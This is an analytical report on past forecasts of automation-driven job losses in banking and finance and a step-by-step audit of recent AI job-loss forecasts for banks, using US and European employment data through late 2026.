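Forecasters who assumed quick savings often started from a machine's best performance. Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70 percent of typists would have a word processor by 1990. In a 1983 Honeywell survey of 1,264 secretaries at larger, information-intensive workplaces, fewer than a quarter had a word processor, personal computer or electronic memory typewriter at their own desk. Saving time also may not cut jobs, because an office with one secretary can halve the time it spends on typing and still need a secretary. Still, assuming quick savings gave Leontief and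 Duchin a better forecast for typists than the official one.

Five forecasters predicted a decline that came much later than they expected. Leontief and Duchin projected 404,000 tellers in 1995, but the actual number did not fall that low until after 2016. Tellers' share of bank jobs rose from 26 percent in 1970 to 30 percent in 1978, but in the 1980s cash machines seemed the obvious reason to expect a decline. When the decline came, phones probably played a larger part than cash machines. The forecasters were therefore wrong about the date and, for tellers, probably about the main cause too.

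The error forecasters are most likely to repeat is treating tasks as whole jobs, because listing what a machine can do is much easier than finding out what else a worker does. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Other occupations vanished because people stopped wanting the service. Partial automation can still eliminate jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that demand for labour in the tasks most exposed to AI fell between 2010 and 2023. They separate this direct effect from the indirect effect of labour moving to other work, and a forecast of jobs needs both.

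Citi and Jenkins made a slightly different mistake by assuming that staff numbers would follow branch numbers. Litan similarly predicted what would happen to one part of a broker's work and assumed the same would happen to the whole job.

People checking a forecast can confuse categories of workers just as forecasters can. Citi's American forecast and Litan's look right only if the checker counts the wrong group. Counting cashiers differently changes the size of Leontief and Duchin's miss but doesn't make their forecast right. Of the forecasters who were very probably wrong, only Opimas published reasoning with too little detail to identify the cause.

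### Missing a decline

Many forecasts also underestimated job losses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics made this mistake most often. In nine of its projections in the preceding sections, it expected growth in occupations that then shrank. Two each were for typists and tellers, and one each for secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, statement clerks, insurance policy clerks and loan officers. In three more, one for typists and two for tellers, it expected a decline but greatly underestimated it. But it also forecast at least two declines that almost certainly did not happen, in teller jobs from 1998 to 2008 and in bank employment from 1996 to 2006.

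These cases are not a fair sample, because the well-documented ones tend to have surprising outcomes. The bureau's review of its 1984 to 1995 projections is more reliable because it covered every occupation the bureau could compare. Those projections also missed about two-thirds of the declines, and much more rarely forecast a decline that did not happen.

The pessimists and the bureau's analysts made different mistakes partly because the pessimists started with the technology, while the bureau started with existing staffing patterns and adjusted them cautiously. As Hunt and Hunt pointed out, it is easier to identify the jobs a machine removes than the ones a growing economy creates. For 1982 to 1995, the bureau projected growth of between 19 and 39 percent for every major occupational group, although changes over the previous ten years had ranged from a 6 percent fall to a 47 percent rise.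 Because it expected all groups to grow at similar rates, the bureau was bound to miss most declines.

### How much fourteen forecasts can prove

All eleven forecasts missed, but this is weaker evidence that people overestimate job losses in finance than it looks, because the forecasts were not independent. Two date from 1984, three from 1992 to 1995, one from 1999 and five from 2015 to 2017, and forecasters in the same few years read the same news and often the same reports. If each forecast had an even chance of being right, eleven independent misses would occur only about once in 2,000 times. If the eleven amount to only four separate attempts, four misses would occur once in sixteen times.

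Even eleven independent misses would not rule out a fairly good method, because forecasters who were right 24 percent of the time would still miss eleven times in a row about once in twenty attempts. The record supports some scepticism about the next forecast of large job losses, but it can't show that such forecasts are nearly always wrong.

Selection bias also affects this list, which probably has too many extreme forecasts because those make better headlines. Some forecasts that came true had no well-known author. For example, programs replaced most floor traders, but that success does not count towards the eleven because no named forecaster on the list had predicted it with a number and a date.

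Sorting the errors involves judgement too. Anyone who already knows that branches grew after 1995 can easily see that Deloitte neglected deregulation. A better test would be to give several auditors the original forecasts without the outcomes and ask them to mark the weak assumptions. If the assumptions they marked turned out to have caused the misses, the list of errors would help in judging new forecasts as well as explaining old ones.

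Economists have drawn a general rule from even less evidence. The story of bank tellers and cash machines covers one occupation in one country, yet Oks calls it a minor parable of the economics profession and says he has heard it from economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

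## Correcting a current forecast of AI job losses in finance

In January 2025 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, forecast that AI would lead banks around the world to cut as many as 200,000 jobs in three to five years. This is a good forecast to correct step by step, because it comes from a survey with published numbers and almost two years of the forecast period have passed. But it predicted much smaller cuts than Citi or Deloitte did, so a correction based on their errors may not suit it.

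### What Bloomberg Intelligence forecast

Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025) carried a Bloomberg article under a headline that changed its forecast. The article gave 200,000 as the maximum number of jobs that global banks would lose. New York State had only 219,100 securities jobs in November 2025, so the headline, taken literally, implied that Wall Street would almost disappear.

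Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 93 chief information and technology officers at banks including Citi, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. On average, they expected to cut a net 3 percent of their workforce, whereas most forecasters don't make clear whether they mean net or gross cuts. The article doesn't give the banks' total employment, but if the 200,000 forecast job cuts are 3 percent of it, the banks employ about 6.7 million people. The article states no conditions for the forecast, which covers a period ending between January 2028 and January 2030.

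Nearly a quarter of the respondents expected cuts of 5 to 10 percent. If those respondents averaged 7.5 percent and nobody expected more than 10, the other three-quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent. Total losses therefore depend on which banks expected the large cuts, and would be well above 3 percent of all staff if those were the biggest banks.

Technology chiefs know what the software can do, but they also have to ask for the money to buy it, and promising savings helps them get that money.

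### Choosing a series and a baseline

No agency counts the world's bank staff, so an auditor can test only part of the forecast. Federally insured American banks are a reasonable choice because they report their staff every quarter. The FDIC counted 2,051,537 full-time-equivalent employees at these banks at the end of 2024. A 3 percent cut would eliminate about 61,500 jobs, leaving about 1.99 million. The FDIC count covers less than a third of the implied 6.7 million, and it leaves out the separate companies through which some banking groups trade securities.

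The baseline is harder to choose because bank staffing was already falling. KBRA's *Banks May Cut More Jobs in AI-Driven Workforce Realignment* puts the peak in the first quarter of 2023. Banks had lost nearly 81,000 jobs by September 2025, according to American Banker's *Bank jobs hit lowest level since prior to pandemic*. The FDIC's count fell by only 4,200 in the first nine months of 2025, so about 77,000 of those losses came before the forecast.

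| Path for US insured banks | Change by end of 2029 | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 2.05 million |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's average | −3% | 1.99 million |
| Decline of 2023 and 2024 continues, about 2% a year | −10% | 1.85 million |

No change in staff numbers is a better baseline than the recent trend, though this is debatable. The trend starts at a peak, after a hiring boom, and staff numbers in late 2024 were close to their level five years earlier. Extending the trend gives a gloomier forecast than the one about AI.

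### Adjusting for demand, regulation and speed

An auditor can write the adjusted forecast as

Staff in 2029 = 2,051,537 × (1 + *b*) × (1 − *a* × *t*)

Here *b* is the change in staff that banks would make without AI, *a* is the net saving from AI, and *t* is the share of that saving that reaches payrolls by the end of 2029. The formula reproduces the forecast when *b* is zero, *a* is 3 percent and *t* is 1.

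The forecast needs little or no correction for demand, because the respondents gave a net figure. However, they seem to have expected slow growth. Eight in ten thought generative AI would raise productivity and revenue by at least 5 percent. If output per worker rises 5 percent while staff fall 3 percent, total output grows by only 1.9 percent over the whole period. Bank loans grew 5.9 percent in 2025 alone, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. But loan balances overstate the growth in work, because they rise with inflation and a loan twice as large rarely takes twice as long to process.

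If the respondents ignored demand, lower prices would win back about half of the lost jobs, assuming pay is half of banks' costs and the demand elasticity is 1. But Bloomberg Intelligence also expected AI to add as much as $180 billion to banks' profits in 2027. If each of the 200,000 jobs cost $100,000 a year, cutting them all would save $20 billion, a ninth of that gain. The profit forecast therefore depends mostly on banks earning more or saving elsewhere, and on keeping the money. Savings that banks keep as profit do not lower prices, so they bring in no extra customers.

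Regulation has a smaller effect. If the two main compliance occupations kept growing as they did between 2016 and 2023, they would add about half a percent to total staff over five years. A net forecast should already include this hiring, and regulators have been loosening the rules since 2025, so the central case includes no adjustment for regulation.

The old forecasts best support a correction for speed, because several of them assumed that savings would arrive quickly and in full. The central case assumes that half of the saving arrives in time (*t* = 0.5). This share is a guess, because delays were common in the old forecasts but there are too few forecasts to estimate it. The correction cuts the forecast loss to 1.5 percent, or about 31,000 jobs.

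The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Range tried | Change in staff by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed without AI | 4% fewer to 4% more | −5.4% to +2.4% |
| Size of the AI saving | 10% to 3% | −5.0% to −1.5% |
| Share of the saving that arrives in time | All to a quarter | −3.0% to −0.8% |
| Compliance work | 0.5% fewer to 0.5% more staff | −2.0% to −1.0% |
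| Demand elasticity | 0 to 1 | −1.5% to −0.8% |

The forecast depends most on how bank employment would change without AI. Banks lost nearly 4 percent of their staff between early 2023 and September 2025, and another decline like that, or a return to the 2023 peak, would outweigh most plausible effects of AI. The assumed size of the saving from AI has the next largest effect, and it is uncertain only in the direction of larger job losses.

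If errors in the five assumptions are independent, an auditor can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. That gives a range from a 7 percent fall to a 2 to 3 percent rise, or 1.91 to 2.10 million staff. The true range probably extends further down, because the errors are not independent. Banks tend to automate more when business is bad, as Spanish banks seem to have done after 2008.

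### What had happened by late 2026

Insured banks lost 4,395 staff in 2025, or 0.2 percent. Spread evenly, the forecast cuts would have meant a loss of 12,300 that year if they took five years, or 20,500 if they took three. After one year, the correction for slow adoption looked right.

Losses sped up in 2026. The table uses payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), in thousands of jobs.

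| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 1,372.3 | 1,346.2 | −1.9% |
| Credit unions and other deposit-takers | 415.2 | 421.4 | +1.5% |
| Lenders that take no deposits | 496.1 | 488.5 | −1.5% |
| Loan brokers, payment processors and similar | 279.4 | 272.0 | −2.6% |
| Securities and investments | 1,147.7 | 1,176.8 | +2.5% |
| Insurance | 3,007.5 | 2,917.8 | −3.0% |

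Deposit-takers as a whole lost 1.1 percent of their jobs in the year. Together with the small fall in 2025, that makes a loss of at least 1.3 percent since the forecast, although the two series do not match exactly. If the forecast loss of 3 percent were spread evenly, it would have reached 1.1 percent by October 2026 on the five-year version and 1.8 percent on the three-year version. Banks were therefore losing jobs at roughly the forecast rate, and halving the forecast because earlier machines spread slowly would so far have made it less accurate.

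The forecast has also been more accurate than a baseline of no change. But it was a forecast about AI, and a correct total does not show that AI caused the change.

Finance and insurance lost 97,000 jobs over the year, while total American employment grew by 0.6 percent. Insurers accounted for 89,700 of the lost jobs, but none of the main forecasts since 2025 is about insurers. Higher interest rates are a good explanation for job losses at mortgage lenders, but a weaker one for most insurers, whose work depends less on borrowing. Insurers employ many people to answer calls and process claims, work that generative AI can do at least in part, so researchers looking for an early effect of AI in finance might do better to start with insurers than with Wall Street.

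The latest monthly figure is in the same direction but adds little evidence. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that financial activities, which include real estate, lost 5,000 jobs in November 2026. The October count had shown a gain of 7,000. Changes this small often reverse when the bureau revises them.

### Other forecasts, and what each one counts

In January 2026, Morgan Stanley made the best-known European forecast, estimating that banks could cut one job in ten by 2030 as they adopted AI and closed branches, according to The Irish Times' *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’* (2026). FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI* reports that the forecast covered 35 lenders with about 2.12 million staff, so a cut of one in ten would be about 212,000 jobs.

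That total is easy to confuse with the number of bank employees in the 27 EU countries, which was 2.13 million in 2025, but the two cover different people. HSBC and UBS, two of the banks that reporters cite in support of the forecast, are British and Swiss, and large banks have staff on several continents. An auditor who checks the forecast against the EU total in 2030 would be using the wrong series, and would be unlikely to notice because the two totals were close at the start.

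The forecast also includes a decline that was under way before generative AI. EU bank staff fell by about 1.4 percent a year between 2015 and 2025. Another five years at that rate would cut staff by 7 percent, so only about 3 of the forecast's 10 percentage points go beyond the trend, and branch closures could account for some of those.

The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* reports that in May 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of job losses to as much as 20 percent, or roughly 400,000 jobs. Since its earlier estimate, banks had announced more cuts and their executives had reported faster productivity gains. Losing 20 percent of jobs in five years is a decline of 4.4 percent a year, about as fast as the number of American tellers fell between 2016 and 2025, but this forecast covers all bank employees.

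Morgan Stanley assumed that banks would make the cuts mainly by not replacing leavers, by early retirement and by negotiated exits. If 7 percent of staff leave each year, banks would have to keep more than six in ten vacancies unfilled over five years, compared with three in ten under the January forecast.

| Forecast | Whom it counts | Change | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, January 2025 | Staff at global banks | Net loss of 3%, up to 200,000 | 2028 to 2030 |
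| Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | Staff of 35 European lenders | Loss of 10%, about 212,000 | 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | European bank staff | Loss of up to 20%, about 400,000 | 2030 |
| BLS, 2026 | US tellers | Net loss of 13% | 2035 |
| BLS, 2026 | US compliance officers | Net gain of 4% | 2035 |
| BLS, 2026 | US financial examiners | Net gain of 9% | 2035 |
| BLS, 2026 | US office and administrative workers, all industries | Net loss of 4.0%, 752,100 | 2035 |

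The figure for office workers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* reports that the previous year's projections also showed falling employment for customer service representatives and for credit authorisers, checkers and clerks.

Two other figures are closer to Frey and Osborne's estimates of what machines could do than to forecasts. Citi said in June 2024 that about 54 percent of banking jobs had a high potential for automation. In 2026 the bureau began sorting occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. According to TechInformed, it combined three studies that compare AI's abilities with the tasks in each job and two that record how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The records of use are an improvement on 2013, when researchers had to judge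 what machines might do. But a worker who uses AI often may produce more, lose work to it, or both, so the levels are little help in predicting how many jobs will remain.

### Correcting twice

It would usually be a mistake to reduce the job losses in the bureau's projections just because older forecasts overstated them. The projected 13 percent fall in tellers already allows for growth in banking, so adding jobs for growing demand would count that growth twice.

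The projections probably need correcting in the opposite direction. The bureau assumes that productivity and technology will advance roughly as they have in the past, and it adjusts for AI only where the evidence for a lasting change is convincing. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. Its recent projections for tellers were also too high by more than a third.

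The bureau's projections can show AI moving jobs between industries and occupations, but they cannot show it causing a general shortage of work, because they assume full employment. If AI raised output per worker by 10 percent in every industry, the bureau's model would raise output by 10 percent and leave the number of jobs unchanged. The projected 3.5 percent growth in all jobs is therefore not evidence against such a shortage.

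Morgan Stanley's forecast is harder to classify. The Next Web describes banks hiring data engineers and AI risk specialists as compliance and back-office staff leave, but it does not say whether the 20 percent already subtracts the new hires. The auditor should correct the forecast for demand and new roles only if it does not.

### Which cuts are due to AI

Big banks are cutting staff while earning record profits. The combined headcount of five of them (Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) fell by more than 10,000 in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly fall since at least early 2020, according to *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. JPMorgan's headcount rose slightly. Wells Fargo's finance chief said the bank expected to operate with fewer people and that AI was helping to speed up the reduction.

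In the autumn, Barclays made the largest job-cut announcement that a bank linked directly to AI. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Barclays plans to cut 5,000 jobs, about 5 percent of its staff, and that 1,000 had already gone by October. The bank said that 60 percent of the cuts, or 3,000 jobs, would be in support functions, where AI means "fewer developers". It gave a less specific reason for the rest. Barclays also expects gross savings of £1.1 billion in 2027. If each job costs £100,000 a year, cutting all 5,000 would save £500 million, so more than half of the savings would have to come from elsewhere.

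Cameron also cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers mentioned AI in 21 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2026, more than any other reason. The figure covers the whole American economy and records the reasons employers give. Some chief executives may prefer to tell investors that a cut is due to AI rather than weak business. Others have reason to avoid the subject. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered had to apologise for suggesting that the bank was replacing lower-value staff with capital.

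Many of the cuts have causes other than AI. Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* lists cost-cutting programmes at UBS, HSBC, BNP Paribas, Citi, Barclays and Standard Chartered in late 2026. UBS is still absorbing Credit Suisse, and a merged bank would need fewer people with or without AI. In the United States, BauerFinancial's *U.S. Banks Shedding Employees* attributes some of the 2025 cuts to regulators' actions against particular banks and some to restructuring.

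BauerFinancial's figures also show that the losses were concentrated. Three big banks lost 16,651 staff in 2025, while all the others together gained about 12,300. Half of American banks added staff and less than a third cut them. If AI were already replacing bank workers everywhere, more small banks should have cut staff, although large banks may have adopted it first.

Most of the fall in jobs since early 2023 came before the end of 2024, when few banks had put generative AI into daily use, and coincided with high interest rates and a weak mortgage market. AI is a more plausible cause of the losses in 2026. If it caused all 19,900 job losses at deposit-takers in the year to October, it removed about 1.1 percent of their jobs. If it caused a fifth of them, the share Challenger reports for the economy, it removed about 0.2 percent. The effect could be larger than 1.1 percent, because without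 AI these lenders might have hired more people to handle their growing business.

Crosman (2026), in *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too*, reports analyses showing that the companies deploying AI most are generally also recruiting more people. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since a growing company has more money for software and needs more staff. Comparing similar teams at one bank, where some teams received the same tool earlier than others, would avoid much of that problem. If the early teams shrank first, the tool would be the likely reason. The research by Hampole and colleagues cannot settle the question for 2026, because its data end in 2023.

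### Fewer juniors

A bank that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks were freezing recruitment in some areas as they deployed AI. According to *全球大行正“达成共识”* (董), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting from June 2026, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey said that banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds. McKinsey advises banks on AI, and the two-thirds figure describes the most extreme case.

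Small changes in total staff can hide large changes in hiring. Suppose a bank has 100,000 employees, 7,000 leave each year, and it normally replaces all of them, 3,000 with new graduates. To shrink by 1 percent a year, it hires 6,000 people. If it makes the whole cut in graduate hiring, that hiring falls by a third, from 3,000 to 2,000.

Bank of America is following a milder version of this policy. It said it would take on 2,000 full-time recruits and 2,000 interns in the summer of 2026 while keeping its total headcount flat. The McKinsey partner also doubted that banks would stop hiring graduates altogether, because today's analysts are future managing directors, whose judgement banks cannot easily hire from outside. But a single bank can save money by training fewer people and recruiting from its rivals later, even if the industry then runs short of experienced staff.

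### Whether AI differs from earlier machines

Earlier software usually took over one part of a job, as in the loan clerk example, where it saved one hour in four. Generative AI can also read an applicant's documents, and some systems can hold a telephone conversation. If it cut a clerk's work on each application from four hours to half an hour of checking, the lender would need eight times as many applications to keep the same number of clerks. Demand has seldom grown that much within a decade, so the usual correction for demand would reduce the forecast job losses only slightly.

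AI also spreads faster than machines that a bank has to install one by one. The United States took about two decades to reach 100,000 cash machines. Barclays began using generative AI to summarise customer calls in October 2025 and had summarised more than 8 million by February, according to 董. But jobs have not been cut as quickly. If each summary saved two minutes of typing, the tool saved about 270,000 hours in four months, equal to the work of about 440 full-time staff, or less than half a percent of Barclays' workforce. The bank said it wanted to improve efficiency and was not using the tool to cut jobs.

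Automation may also create fewer new technology jobs this time. Goldman Sachs added technology staff for years as programs replaced its share traders, but AI now writes software too, and Barclays expects to need fewer developers because of it. Banks will still want some new technical staff. The Next Web notes that the European Central Bank is pressing them to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted hacking, which takes such staff.

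Compliance is the hardest case to judge. New rules created jobs in the past because people had to do the checking. If AI can read a customer's file and clear an alert, regulators could demand more checks without banks hiring anyone. Morgan Stanley expects many of the European cuts to be in compliance. Farley expected something similar in 2017 and was wrong, but software then could only raise alerts and gather files.

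The main obstacle there is liability, which can also limit the savings in lending. Suppose the lender's lawyers insist that a clerk recheck every document the AI has read, which takes two hours per application. With the same technology, the saving falls from seven-eighths to a half, and the lender needs twice as many applications to keep its clerks, instead of eight times as many. Much of the disagreement over AI and bank jobs is about whether banks and regulators will accept work that no person has checked.

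Evidence on demand is mixed. Securities firms added 29,100 jobs in the year to October 2026, although much of their work is the kind of reading and writing AI does well. *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters* (Place, 2026) reports that American banks have been opening more branches than they close for three quarters in a row, the first sustained rise in 17 years. That may slow the decline in teller jobs, since phones drew customers away from branches but banks now seem to value branches again. On the other hand, insured banks lent more in 2025 with slightly fewer staff. Some of the growth in lending jobs is also going to credit unions, which increased their staff by 11.7 percent in four years while bank staffing hardly grew, according to KBRA's *Bank Hiring Reverses Course Despite Loan Growth Rebound*.

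Change inside banks is also slow, and even Antony Jenkins, despite his 2015 forecast, now says so. In 2026 he said that banks would spend the next several years adopting AI for single uses, and that no bank run entirely by AI agents was in sight. His more cautious view fits how his earlier forecast turned out, and it carries some weight because he still sells software to banks and would benefit from faster adoption.

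European labour law also slows cuts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain give works councils and unions a say in large redundancies, a constraint American banks do not face. These rules protect current employees much better than they protect the number of jobs, because a bank can reach the same headcount a few years later by not filling vacancies.
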